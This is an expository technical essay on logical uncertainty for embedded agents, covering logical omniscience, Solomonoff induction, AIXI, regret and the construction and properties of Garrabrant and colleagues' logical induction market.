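# Logical uncertainty in embedded agents: bounded computation, Turing reinforcement learning and naturalized induction

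## What it means to be uncertain about a computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not computed or proved. For example, the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, and a short program would eventually print it, but nobody knows what it is. Yee's website for *y-cruncher*, a program that computes π, lists the record as of October 2026 as 314 trillion digits (about $3 \times 10^{14}$), which took 110 days on a 384-core server. Someone betting on whether the $10^{100}$th digit is a 7 can reasonably put the chance at 10%, but it may be hard to explain what the 10% is a probability of.

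The problem matters to the mathematical theory of rational agents. An agent that is a physical part of its world has limited time to compute, and much of what it needs to know, including what it will do next, is the output of some computation.

Uncertainty about a computation differs from uncertainty about an unseen coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, illustrates the difference with an observer who knows which algorithm a computer runs and wants to know its output. The observer may be unsure because the input came from a hidden coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical, and only an observation removes it. Or the observer may know the input but lack the time to work through the algorithm, which might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. This uncertainty is logical,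 and thinking is enough to remove it. In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues noted that long thought could rightly move a probability for the $10^{100}$th digit from 10% to nearly 0 or 1 without new sensory data, while no amount of thought about a fair coin moves anyone from 50%.

Which facts are logically uncertain depends on the reasoner's equipment. In Yee's benchmarks, several recent laptops compute the first 25 million digits of π in under half a second, so the 87,653rd digit is uncertain only to someone without a computer at hand. Most practical questions involve both logical and empirical uncertainty. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may not know what load it will carry, and may also not have worked out how a given load would affect the design, even when every dimension is specified.

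### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory handles the coin well and has no place for the digit. Three lines show why. Suppose that $A$ implies $B$, so that $B$ is true whenever $A$ is. Then

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$$

$$P(B) \ge P(A)$$

$$P(\text{any theorem}) \ge P(1+1=2) = 1$$

The second line follows because no probability is negative, and the third because every statement, including "1+1=2", implies any theorem. Now suppose the $10^{100}$th digit is an 8. Then "the digit is not a 7" is a theorem, so a reasoner whose probabilities obey the rules must already be certain of it and cannot give the sensible answer of 10% for the probability that the digit is a 7.

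Logical omniscience is the built-in assumption that a reasoner already believes every consequence of its beliefs. Bayes' theorem does not remove this assumption. Updating on evidence $E$ replaces $P(H)$ with $P(H \text{ and } E)/P(E)$, and the two are equal if $E$ is a theorem with probability 1. Learning a proof of $E$ therefore leaves the reasoner's probabilities unchanged, although it changes real mathematicians' beliefs a good deal. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues later called the task of reasoning without the assumption "logical non-omniscience" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

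One obvious fix is to require $P(B) \ge P(A)$ only after the reasoner has proved that $A$ implies $B$. That permits a probability of 10%, but it also permits 99.9%, so something else has to determine which probabilities are reasonable before a proof arrives. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, treats probabilities as market prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit without limit.

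### Calibration when the facts are fixed

We can justify a probability for a coin toss by the frequency of heads over repeated tosses. Repeating the computation of the $10^{100}$th digit of π only produces the same digit again, so the frequency has to come from a class of similar questions. A reasoner is well calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a probability near $p$, a fraction of about $p$ are true. For example, suppose it gives a probability to the claim "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" for many values of $n$ where it can't compute the digit. If about one claim in ten is true, giving each a probability of 10% is well calibrated, and giving each 99.9% is very badly calibrated.

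The right class depends on what the reasoner can tell apart with little computation. If someone found a quick test for whether a distant digit is odd, the claims would fall into two groups. The appropriate probability of a 7 would become 0 for the even digits and about 20% for the odd ones, even though the digits themselves had not changed.

Even with a natural class, the frequency of true statements may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own very distant digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot compute these digits should assign each statement a probability of 50%. But each cluster is so much larger than all the earlier ones combined that the running frequency of truth is above 90% after each true cluster and below 10% after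 each false one. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, even though the probabilities are right.

The calibration theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical induction allows for this. It covers sequences of statements that a program can list quickly and that are each provable or refutable. Suppose infinitely many statements in such a sequence receive a probability between $a$ and $b$. If the frequency of truth among them converges, it converges to a value between $a$ and $b$. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. They point out that this property is fairly weak, because a reasoner can assign 80% to statements it is sure of to raise the success rate of its other 80% claims. They therefore also proved a stronger result, roughly that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in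 the probabilities, again with conditions on convergence or on how soon the reasoner learns the answers.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A reasoner who bets on digits only has to predict. For an agent that also acts, the best-known ideal model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI builds on a prior (an assignment of probabilities before any evidence) that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In the notation of Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the prior probability that a sequence of data begins with the string $x$ is

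$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, which are the chances of producing those programs by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Short explanations therefore start with more weight, but every computable explanation starts with some. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the prior probability of the string so far with that symbol added, divided by the prior probability of the string so far. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the data.

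AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. It chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weight for all the programs $q$ that would produce exactly this history of observations and rewards in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket is the total future reward. The alternating sums average over what the environment might send back, and the maxima pick the best action at every later step. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that learning happens by eliminating programs once they conflict with the history.

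AIXI is uncertain only about which program is the environment. It has no uncertainty about what a given program outputs, because its formula uses the outputs of all programs as if somebody had already run them. This is again logical omniscience, in this case about programs. Hutter acknowledged that AIXI neglects computation time. In 2012 he added that deduction is not part of its architecture, though he hoped that logical reasoning would emerge where it helps to collect reward.

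No program can implement AIXI. Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually stop changing, but can never confirm that they have stopped. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites a later result suggesting that AIXI may be even harder to compute, unless nearly optimal actions are acceptable. Researchers still use AIXI as a benchmark. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it marks the upper bound of a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments. That measure is also uncomputable.

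### Realizability and regret

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not suspect that the game is simulating the player. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy or slow its reasoning.

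Theorems about such agents usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Game theorists call the same condition a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that when this condition holds, Bayesian predictions converge to the true distribution even if the future does not resemble the past.

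A Bayesian mixture has a bounded loss relative to each of its hypotheses, even if none of them is true. It gives any data at least $P(h)$ times the probability that the hypothesis $h$ gives them, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/P(h))$. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists problems that can occur despite this bound. The probabilities may be uncalibrated, estimates of hidden quantities may be bad, and the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever. A fair coin can produce this oscillation if the only hypotheses are a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Each head triples the odds in favor of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. The odds fluctuate without limit in both directions, so the reasoner keeps switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

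Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses, is no longer a mild assumption for AIXI when AIXI is part of the world. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is less computable than any of them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the problem as unrealizable for a version of AIXI that models its own actions as well as its observations.

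A learning agent's performance is usually measured by its regret, the difference between the reward that the best policy for the true environment would earn and the reward that the agent earns. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. No agent can achieve sublinear regret in every environment. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to nothing, with no way back. Two possible environments differ only in which door is the good one. Whatever the agent's policy, in at least one of them it fails to take the good door with probability at least one half, so its expected regret there after $T$ steps is about $T/2$ or more. The bad door is a trap, an action whose harm no later action can undo. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016)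 showed that sublinear regret is impossible in general environments, and that in recoverable ones it follows from a weaker property, asymptotic optimality in mean.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually do as well as is possible from its position at that time, while sublinear regret is relative to what was possible at the start. Asymptotic optimality is the weaker standard, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that an agent in a trap meets it trivially, because all its actions are equally bad. AIXI does not always meet even this weaker standard, because it may stop exploring too early.

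### An agent inside its world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, holds the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, is made of the same material, and faces three limits at once.

A bounded agent cannot run every program, so it cannot compute AIXI's sum over all environments. Even when it can write down a single hypothesis, it may not be able to work out in time what the hypothesis predicts. It is then uncertain about the consequences of its own hypotheses, just as anyone is uncertain about the $10^{100}$th digit of π.

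Emmy also cannot hold a full model of her world, because the world is larger than she is and includes her. A fully detailed model would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy herself. None of her hypotheses therefore describes the true world exactly, so the realizability assumption fails and the guarantees that depend on it no longer hold.

Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and compare the results of different presses. Emmy's next action is itself a fact about her world, and if she is a program, it is an output that she has not yet computed. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own source code would know its choice before making it.

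There is some reason to hope that one method can handle all these limits. If an action is the output of a program, then a sound way to form beliefs about programs one hasn't run should also apply to the action. The size of the world may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. A few lines of code determine every digit of π, and the laws of a vast world might likewise have a description short enough for Emmy to store. She would then be uncertain mainly about what follows from that description.

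But to learn from experience as part of the world, she would still need a bridge rule that translates that description into her own observations and actions. This is the problem of naturalized induction. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the problems caused by an agent's knowledge of its own behavior. Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant of AIXI that has unlimited computing power and can reason about worlds containing agents like itself, so self-reference and bounded computation may be largely separate problems. They would still be connected if a proper account of limited computation also helped an agent with a world too large to model and with a choice it has not yet made.

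## Probabilities for unproved statements, 1967 to 2016

Philosophers and logicians sought a replacement for logical omniscience long before anyone wanted one for artificial agents. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner's probabilities need to be consistent with a logical implication only once the reasoner knows about it, which leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a bounded reasoner's probabilities need to be consistent only within a limited set of sentences under consideration. Neither proposal included a program that keeps improving its probabilities for all sentences as it runs.

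Other work started from the beliefs that a reasoner would reach after unlimited thought. Gaifman had worked out in 1964 what makes such beliefs coherent. Theorems have probability 1 and contradictions 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, showed that coherent probabilities can meet further requirements, including that a sentence has probability 0 only if it can be disproved and 1 only if it can be proved, and that belief in a general law approaches certainty as the reasoner checks more and more of its cases. But Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate probabilities that meet both of these requirements along with a weak form of coherence. Any algorithm must therefore fail at least one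 of the three, and logical induction fails the one about general laws.

Abram Demski's 2012 prior has a computable approximation. Roughly, the prior builds a random theory by drawing sentences one at a time, short ones more often, and keeping each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. The approximation's probabilities are coherent in the limit. This is a weak guarantee, because a reasoner could give 100% to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit.

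Two 2016 papers dealt with what to believe about a sentence before it is settled. Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares defined inductive coherence, which requires a reasoner to learn certain logical relationships between sentences before it can settle them. For example, if an efficient program lists triples of sentences and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true, the sum of the three probabilities must approach 1. Inductive coherence does not require the reasoner to learn how often distant digits of π are 7s. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied such frequencies with a forecaster that predicts the results of long computations from those of shorter ones, even though the answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive. They had to score its predictions on questions spaced widely enough that each answer arrives before the next question. Their method handles frequencies but not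 logical relationships between different questions. Logical induction, which appeared in September 2016, handles both.

### Beliefs as prices

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities must obey the usual rules of probability, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer them a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for logical facts, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem the person doesn't can make a guaranteed profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required protection only against bookmakers with limited computing power.

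In Garrabrant and colleagues' model, the reasoner publishes a list of prices every day. A share in a sentence $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day $n$, $P_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$. If the probability is 50%, anyone may buy shares from the reasoner or sell shares to it at 50 cents each. A slow theorem prover also adds to a list of proved sentences. By day $n$, the list might contain every sentence that can be proved in at most $n$ characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

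A trader is a program that produces an order each day. The program must be efficient, meaning its running time on day $n$ is at most some fixed polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$. The order is a formula that turns prices into quantities, for example "at price $p$, buy $0.10 - p$ shares", where a negative quantity means a sale. These formulas must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order.

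One of the traders in *Logical Induction* compares the price of $\phi$ with the price of "not not $\phi$", buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one. It profits from any difference between the two prices without needing to know whether $\phi$ is true. A trader can correct one small inconsistency like this and ignore everything else, whereas each hypothesis in Solomonoff's method has to predict all of the data.

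To measure profit, Garrabrant and colleagues consider all the ways of labeling sentences true or false that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. They call these labelings worlds, and a world is plausible on day $n$ if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every sentence proved by then. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$ and $W(\cdot)$ is the value of some holdings in the world $W$, the trader's possible net worths are

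$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound and no upper bound, meaning that the trader risks a finite amount and its possible winnings have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day $t$, the trader has risked about $t/2$ dollars by then. After that it gains 50 cents every day without risk, so it exploits the market.

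A trader can profit from buying shares in a sentence that is never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, spending \$5. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world. A market that kept offering these prices would be exploitable, so the criterion also constrains the prices of sentences that can't be proved or disproved.

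### Selling the digit 7

Suppose that on each day $n$ the reasoner must price the sentence "this digit of π is a 7" for a digit so distant that it will take far longer than $n$ days to compute. (Garrabrant and colleagues pick the digits with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast.) Suppose also that one in ten of these digits is a 7, that no efficient method predicts which, and that the reasoner always sets the price at 0.15.

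A trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 such sentences receives \$150 and eventually pays out about \$100, an average gain of 5 cents a share. But the answers come late. If the trader sold a share every day, it could have thousands of unsettled shares at once, and in one plausible world all of those digits are 7s. Its possible losses would then have no limit.

The trader therefore never has more than one unsettled share outstanding. It spends a little time each day checking whether the theorem prover has settled its old sales, and sells again only after it finds that it has. It may notice an answer late, but it always notices eventually, so its total sales still grow without limit. After selling $S$ shares, its net worth in every plausible world is at least about

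$$0.15\,S - 0.10\,S - 1 = 0.05\,S - 1$$

The final 1 covers the worst case for the unsettled share. An unlucky early run of 7s can temporarily worsen the trader's position, but only by a finite amount if the frequency of 7s converges to one tenth. The trader therefore exploits the market. A trader who buys can do the same if the price is always 0.05, and similar traders can exploit any price that differs from 0.10 by more than some fixed amount infinitely often. In a logical inductor, the price of each new sentence on its own day must approach 0.10. The price of any particular sentence later moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known.

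The theorem behind this example covers any sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that an efficient program can list and that the axioms can each prove or refute. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if every efficient rule for selecting sentences, including rules that respond continuously to the prices, picks out true ones with a limiting frequency of $p$. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that in this case

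$$P_n(\phi_n) \to p$$

Nobody has proved that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, so the 10% follows from the theorem together with a widely held conjecture.

A stronger version of the theorem requires the frequency to converge only when the selected sentences are far enough apart for the earlier answers to become known. It covers the growing clusters of statements that share a single digit, even though their running frequency of truth never converges. If the digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor's probabilities for those statements approach the correct 50%.

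### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a market can meet this criterion. For every theorem prover of this kind, there is a program whose prices form a logical inductor. The program has three parts. The first finds prices that a given trader can't profit from, the second keeps traders within a budget, and the third combines all efficient traders into one.

**Finding prices.** Prices depend on what the trader will order, and the order depends on the prices. To break this circle, take the trader's formula for the day, which mentions only finitely many sentences. Start from any list of prices $V$ for those sentences and let $T(V)[\phi]$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that the trader would buy at those prices. Then adjust each price by adding the number of shares, while keeping the result between 0 and 1:

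$$\text{fix}(V)(\phi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\big)$$

Adding a quantity to a price makes no economic sense, but it moves the price in the right direction. Because traders' formulas are continuous, this adjustment is a continuous map from a cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

At a fixed point, the trader buys a share only if its price is already 1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise the price, and sells only if the price is already 0. Nobody can profit by buying at \$1 something that pays at most \$1, or by selling for nothing something that may pay \$1, so the trader makes no profit in any world. If the trader buys $0.10 - p$ shares, the adjusted price is $p + 0.10 - p = 0.10$ for every $p$, so the fixed point is 0.10 and no trade takes place. If the trader buys one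 share at any price, the fixed point is 1.

A fixed point may involve irrational prices, which the program cannot write down, so the program goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists near the fixed point. The program can check each list because worlds can differ in only finitely many ways on the sentences in the order. The trader's gains over all days then add up to at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$ dollar.

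**Budgets.** This defeats one trader, and there are infinitely many. The natural step is to merge them into a single trader and defeat that. But some traders take larger and larger risks, and their losses could cancel out the profits of a trader that had found a real flaw in the prices. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars. If the trader's losses have already reached $b$ in some plausible world, it stops trading. Otherwise the algorithm multiplies its whole order for the day by

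$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{\text{loss on today's order in } W}{b + \text{net worth so far in } W}\right)}$$

where the minimum is over the plausible worlds. Suppose the budget is \$10 and the trader has lost \$6 in some world, so \$4 remain. If today's order would lose \$8 in that world, the algorithm halves the order. Traders that never come near their limit trade exactly as before. Any trader that exploits the market has some finite limit on its losses, so it still exploits the market under a large enough budget.

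**Combining the traders.** No program can decide in general whether another program is efficient, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$ it runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows, and if no valid order has come out by then, that trader does nothing. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The $k$th trader joins on day $k$, and because nobody knows in advance what budget it needs, it joins with every whole-dollar budget at once. If $B_n^{k,b}$ is the order of the $k$th trader under budget $b$, the combined order is

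$$F_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}$$

On any given day, all sufficiently large budgets have no effect on the trades, so the program can add up their infinitely many terms in one step. The weights also limit the combined trader's losses. The version with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars, so the total loss is at most $\sum_k\sum_b 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$ dollars. If the $k$th trader could exploit the market with budget $b$, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction $2^{-k-b}$ of its unlimited winnings, minus at most \$2, and would exploit the market too.

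Each day the algorithm works out the combined order from the previous days' prices and then sets new prices that the order cannot profit from. The combined trader never gains more than \$1 in total, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### What the prices converge to

Garrabrant and colleagues derived all their other results from the criterion alone, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. These results therefore hold for every logical inductor, given consistent axioms.

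The first result is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit $P_\infty(\phi)$. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share each time it fell and sell it each time it rose, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle.

These limits are also coherent in Gaifman's sense. Suppose the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents. A trader could wait for the proof and then gain 5 cents a day forever. Similar traders could exploit prices that violate additivity. $P_\infty$ is therefore a probability distribution over all complete and consistent assignments of truth values to sentences. It gives every theorem probability 1, so the limiting beliefs are logically omniscient even though the reasoner is not at any finite time.

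Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute keep a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose the price of such a sentence tended to 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, a third for at most 12.5 cents and so on, and never spend more than \$1. There is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true and every share pays \$1, so the possible winnings have no limit. The trader never collects any of this money, but it still counts as exploiting the market. The argument also gives a numerical bound. If the axioms do not refute $\phi$, and $\kappa(\phi)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\phi$, then

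$$P_\infty(\phi) \ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$$

for some constant $C > 0$ that is the same for all sentences.

This is the same kind of preference for simplicity as in Solomonoff's prior $M$. Suppose we add new symbols to the language to stand for a stream of observed bits, about which the axioms imply nothing. For every finite string of bits $\sigma$, the limiting probability that the stream begins with $\sigma$ is at least a fixed fraction of $M(\sigma)$. A logical inductor in the limit therefore predicts data about as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant. The reverse does not hold, because some strings have a far higher probability under $P_\infty$ than under $M$. For example, let the stream give the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic in some fixed order. $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of streams that are consistent and make all the axioms of Peano arithmetic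 true, while $M$ does not. One could try to build a logical reasoner by updating $M$ on the axioms one at a time, but the probability of the accumulated evidence would go to zero and the conditional probabilities might then be badly behaved.

### Learning before the proof arrives

Demski's prior of 2012 was already coherent in the limit. The main advance was in what a logical inductor gets right early. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that are all theorems. Then

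$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1$$

no matter how long the proofs are. If they refute every sentence instead, the prices go to 0. This is the frequency theorem with $p = 1$ (or 0), because any way of selecting from a list of theorems yields only true sentences.

For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though no single proof covers all inputs. The sentence "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the theorem prover may not finish the run until day $2^n$ or much later. A logical inductor still learns to give the sentence a probability near 1 by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

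The prices also come to satisfy relationships among sentences whose truth values remain unknown. For the same program, the probabilities of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of 1 on the day, however hard it is to tell which is right. The general theorem covers any linear inequality that holds among the truth values and that an efficient program can generate. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven probabilities come to total about 3, even as other evidence changes the individual probabilities.

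The result that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in the prices also has an exact form. Let $w_i$ be weights between 0 and 1 that select sentences from the list, that an efficient rule can generate from the prices, and that have an infinite sum. For sentences that the axioms settle, the average error is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i) - \text{truth}_i\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}$$

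where $\text{truth}_i$ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. This average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. It is guaranteed to converge if the selected sentences are so far apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. A logical inductor can't do this either, but it does well on many of the cases that matter. If an efficient method lists programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day $n$ to the $n$th program halting approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the programs run for an enormous time. If the listed programs never halt, the probability it assigns on day $n$ to the $n$th program halting within $f(n)$ steps approaches 0 for any computable function $f$, even if the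 axioms can't prove that the programs never halt.

Gödel showed that a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For any computable function $f$, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than $f(n)$ symbols. But its probability for the unrestricted claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to a value below 1, because the axioms do not prove that claim.

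### Self-knowledge and the liar paradox

A program computes the prices, so there are sentences about them, such as "on day $n$ the price of $\phi$ is above 70 cents". An agent that has to predict its own behavior needs accurate beliefs about sentences like this, but exact self-knowledge can lead to contradiction. Gödel's methods allow one to write an arithmetic sentence $\chi_n$ that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If a reasoner is certain that $\chi_n$ is true, its price for $\chi_n$ is \$1, which makes the sentence false. If it is certain that $\chi_n$ is false, its price is 0, which makes the sentence true. Intermediate prices do not help if the reasoner knows them exactly. At a price of 60 cents, for instance, it would know that $\chi_n$ is true and should raise the price to \$1.

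Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, except very close to a boundary. Take any efficiently listable sentences $\phi_n$, any bounds $a$ and $b$, and any margins $\delta_n$ that an efficient program can compute and that shrink to zero. Then there are errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that

$$\text{if } a + \delta_n < P_n(\phi_n) < b - \delta_n, \text{ then } P_n(\text{“}a < P_n(\phi_n) < b\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$$

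If the price is outside the range by more than $\delta_n$, the probability of the quoted sentence is below $\varepsilon_n$. The theorem does not cover prices within $\delta_n$ of $a$ or $b$.

This gap is enough to avoid the paradox. If the price of $\chi_n$ were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, $\chi_n$ would be true on those days, and a trader could profit by buying at 79 cents or less and collecting \$1. If it were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for any margin, so

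$$P_n(\chi_n) \to 0.80$$

The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. As far as any such trader can detect, the price is below 80 cents about 80% of the time, so 80 cents is the right price. Someone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price afterward and settle whether $\chi_n$ was true.

This works because orders must be continuous in the prices. If a trader could buy one share of $\chi_n$ at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any price from 80 cents up, no price would be stable. A continuous trader must order zero shares at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, and the algorithm can choose that price. In effect, traders see the prices with finite precision. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that such limited precision is a general way for bounded reasoners to avoid paradoxes of self-reference,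 but have not proved this.

They also proved that a logical inductor's current probability for $\phi_n$ approaches its current expectation of the probability it will have on day $f(n)$, where $f(n)$ is a later day that is reasonably easy to compute. So it does not persistently predict that its probabilities will rise tomorrow while leaving them low today. An ideal Bayesian has the same property for new observations, and here it extends to the results of further thinking.

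Self-trust is a stronger property. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give $\phi$ a probability above $p$, then it gives $\phi$ a probability of at least $p$ now:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The exact theorem replaces the condition "$P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p$" with a quantity $I$ that is 0 for later probabilities up to $p$ and rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above $p$. If $E_n$ is the expected value on day $n$, the current expectation of $I$ counted only where $\phi_n$ is true satisfies

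$$E_n\big(\text{truth}(\phi_n)\cdot I\big) \gtrsim p \cdot E_n(I)$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall goes to zero as $n$ grows. The gradual rise is necessary. Let $\phi$ be the claim that its own later price will be below 50 cents. Supposing that the later price is exactly 50 cents or more, $\phi$ is false, and the reasoner should give it a probability near 0 rather than 50%. With a sharp condition the theorem would be false for this sentence. With the gradual one, a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in ordinary cases and can still recognize that they will be wrong about some paradoxical sentences.

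### What the criterion leaves open

Logical induction is far too slow to use. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices by brute force, and it runs more traders against them each day. Garrabrant and colleagues did not calculate its running time, which depends on the order in which it lists the traders and prices, but they called it "abysmal". They argue that it should be compared with Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can run but which has still influenced practical methods for combining many predictors. The construction also does not depend on polynomial time. Restricting the market to linear-time traders would give a faster reasoner that learns fewer patterns. They left open whether an approximation with simple traders and a narrow subject would work well in practice. Vadim Kosoy, who worked on polynomial-time estimators in 2016, instead fixed a time limit and looked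 for the best estimate within it.

The slow convergence is a more serious problem, because part of it is unavoidable. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence $\phi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a deadline after which the price of $\phi$ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$ if $\phi$ is a theorem. We could then decide whether $\phi$ is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof of $\phi$ and for an $\varepsilon$ and a day after its deadline on which the price is at most $1 - \varepsilon$. If $\phi$ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that can describe computations, so no logical inductor has a computable deadline that works for all sentences. Narrower classes of sentences may still have useful computable bounds.

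The criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first $10^{100}$ days. The 10% for a distant digit of π therefore describes how prices eventually behave over a sequence of digits, and a reasoner that assigns 99.9% to one value for such a digit today can still satisfy the criterion.

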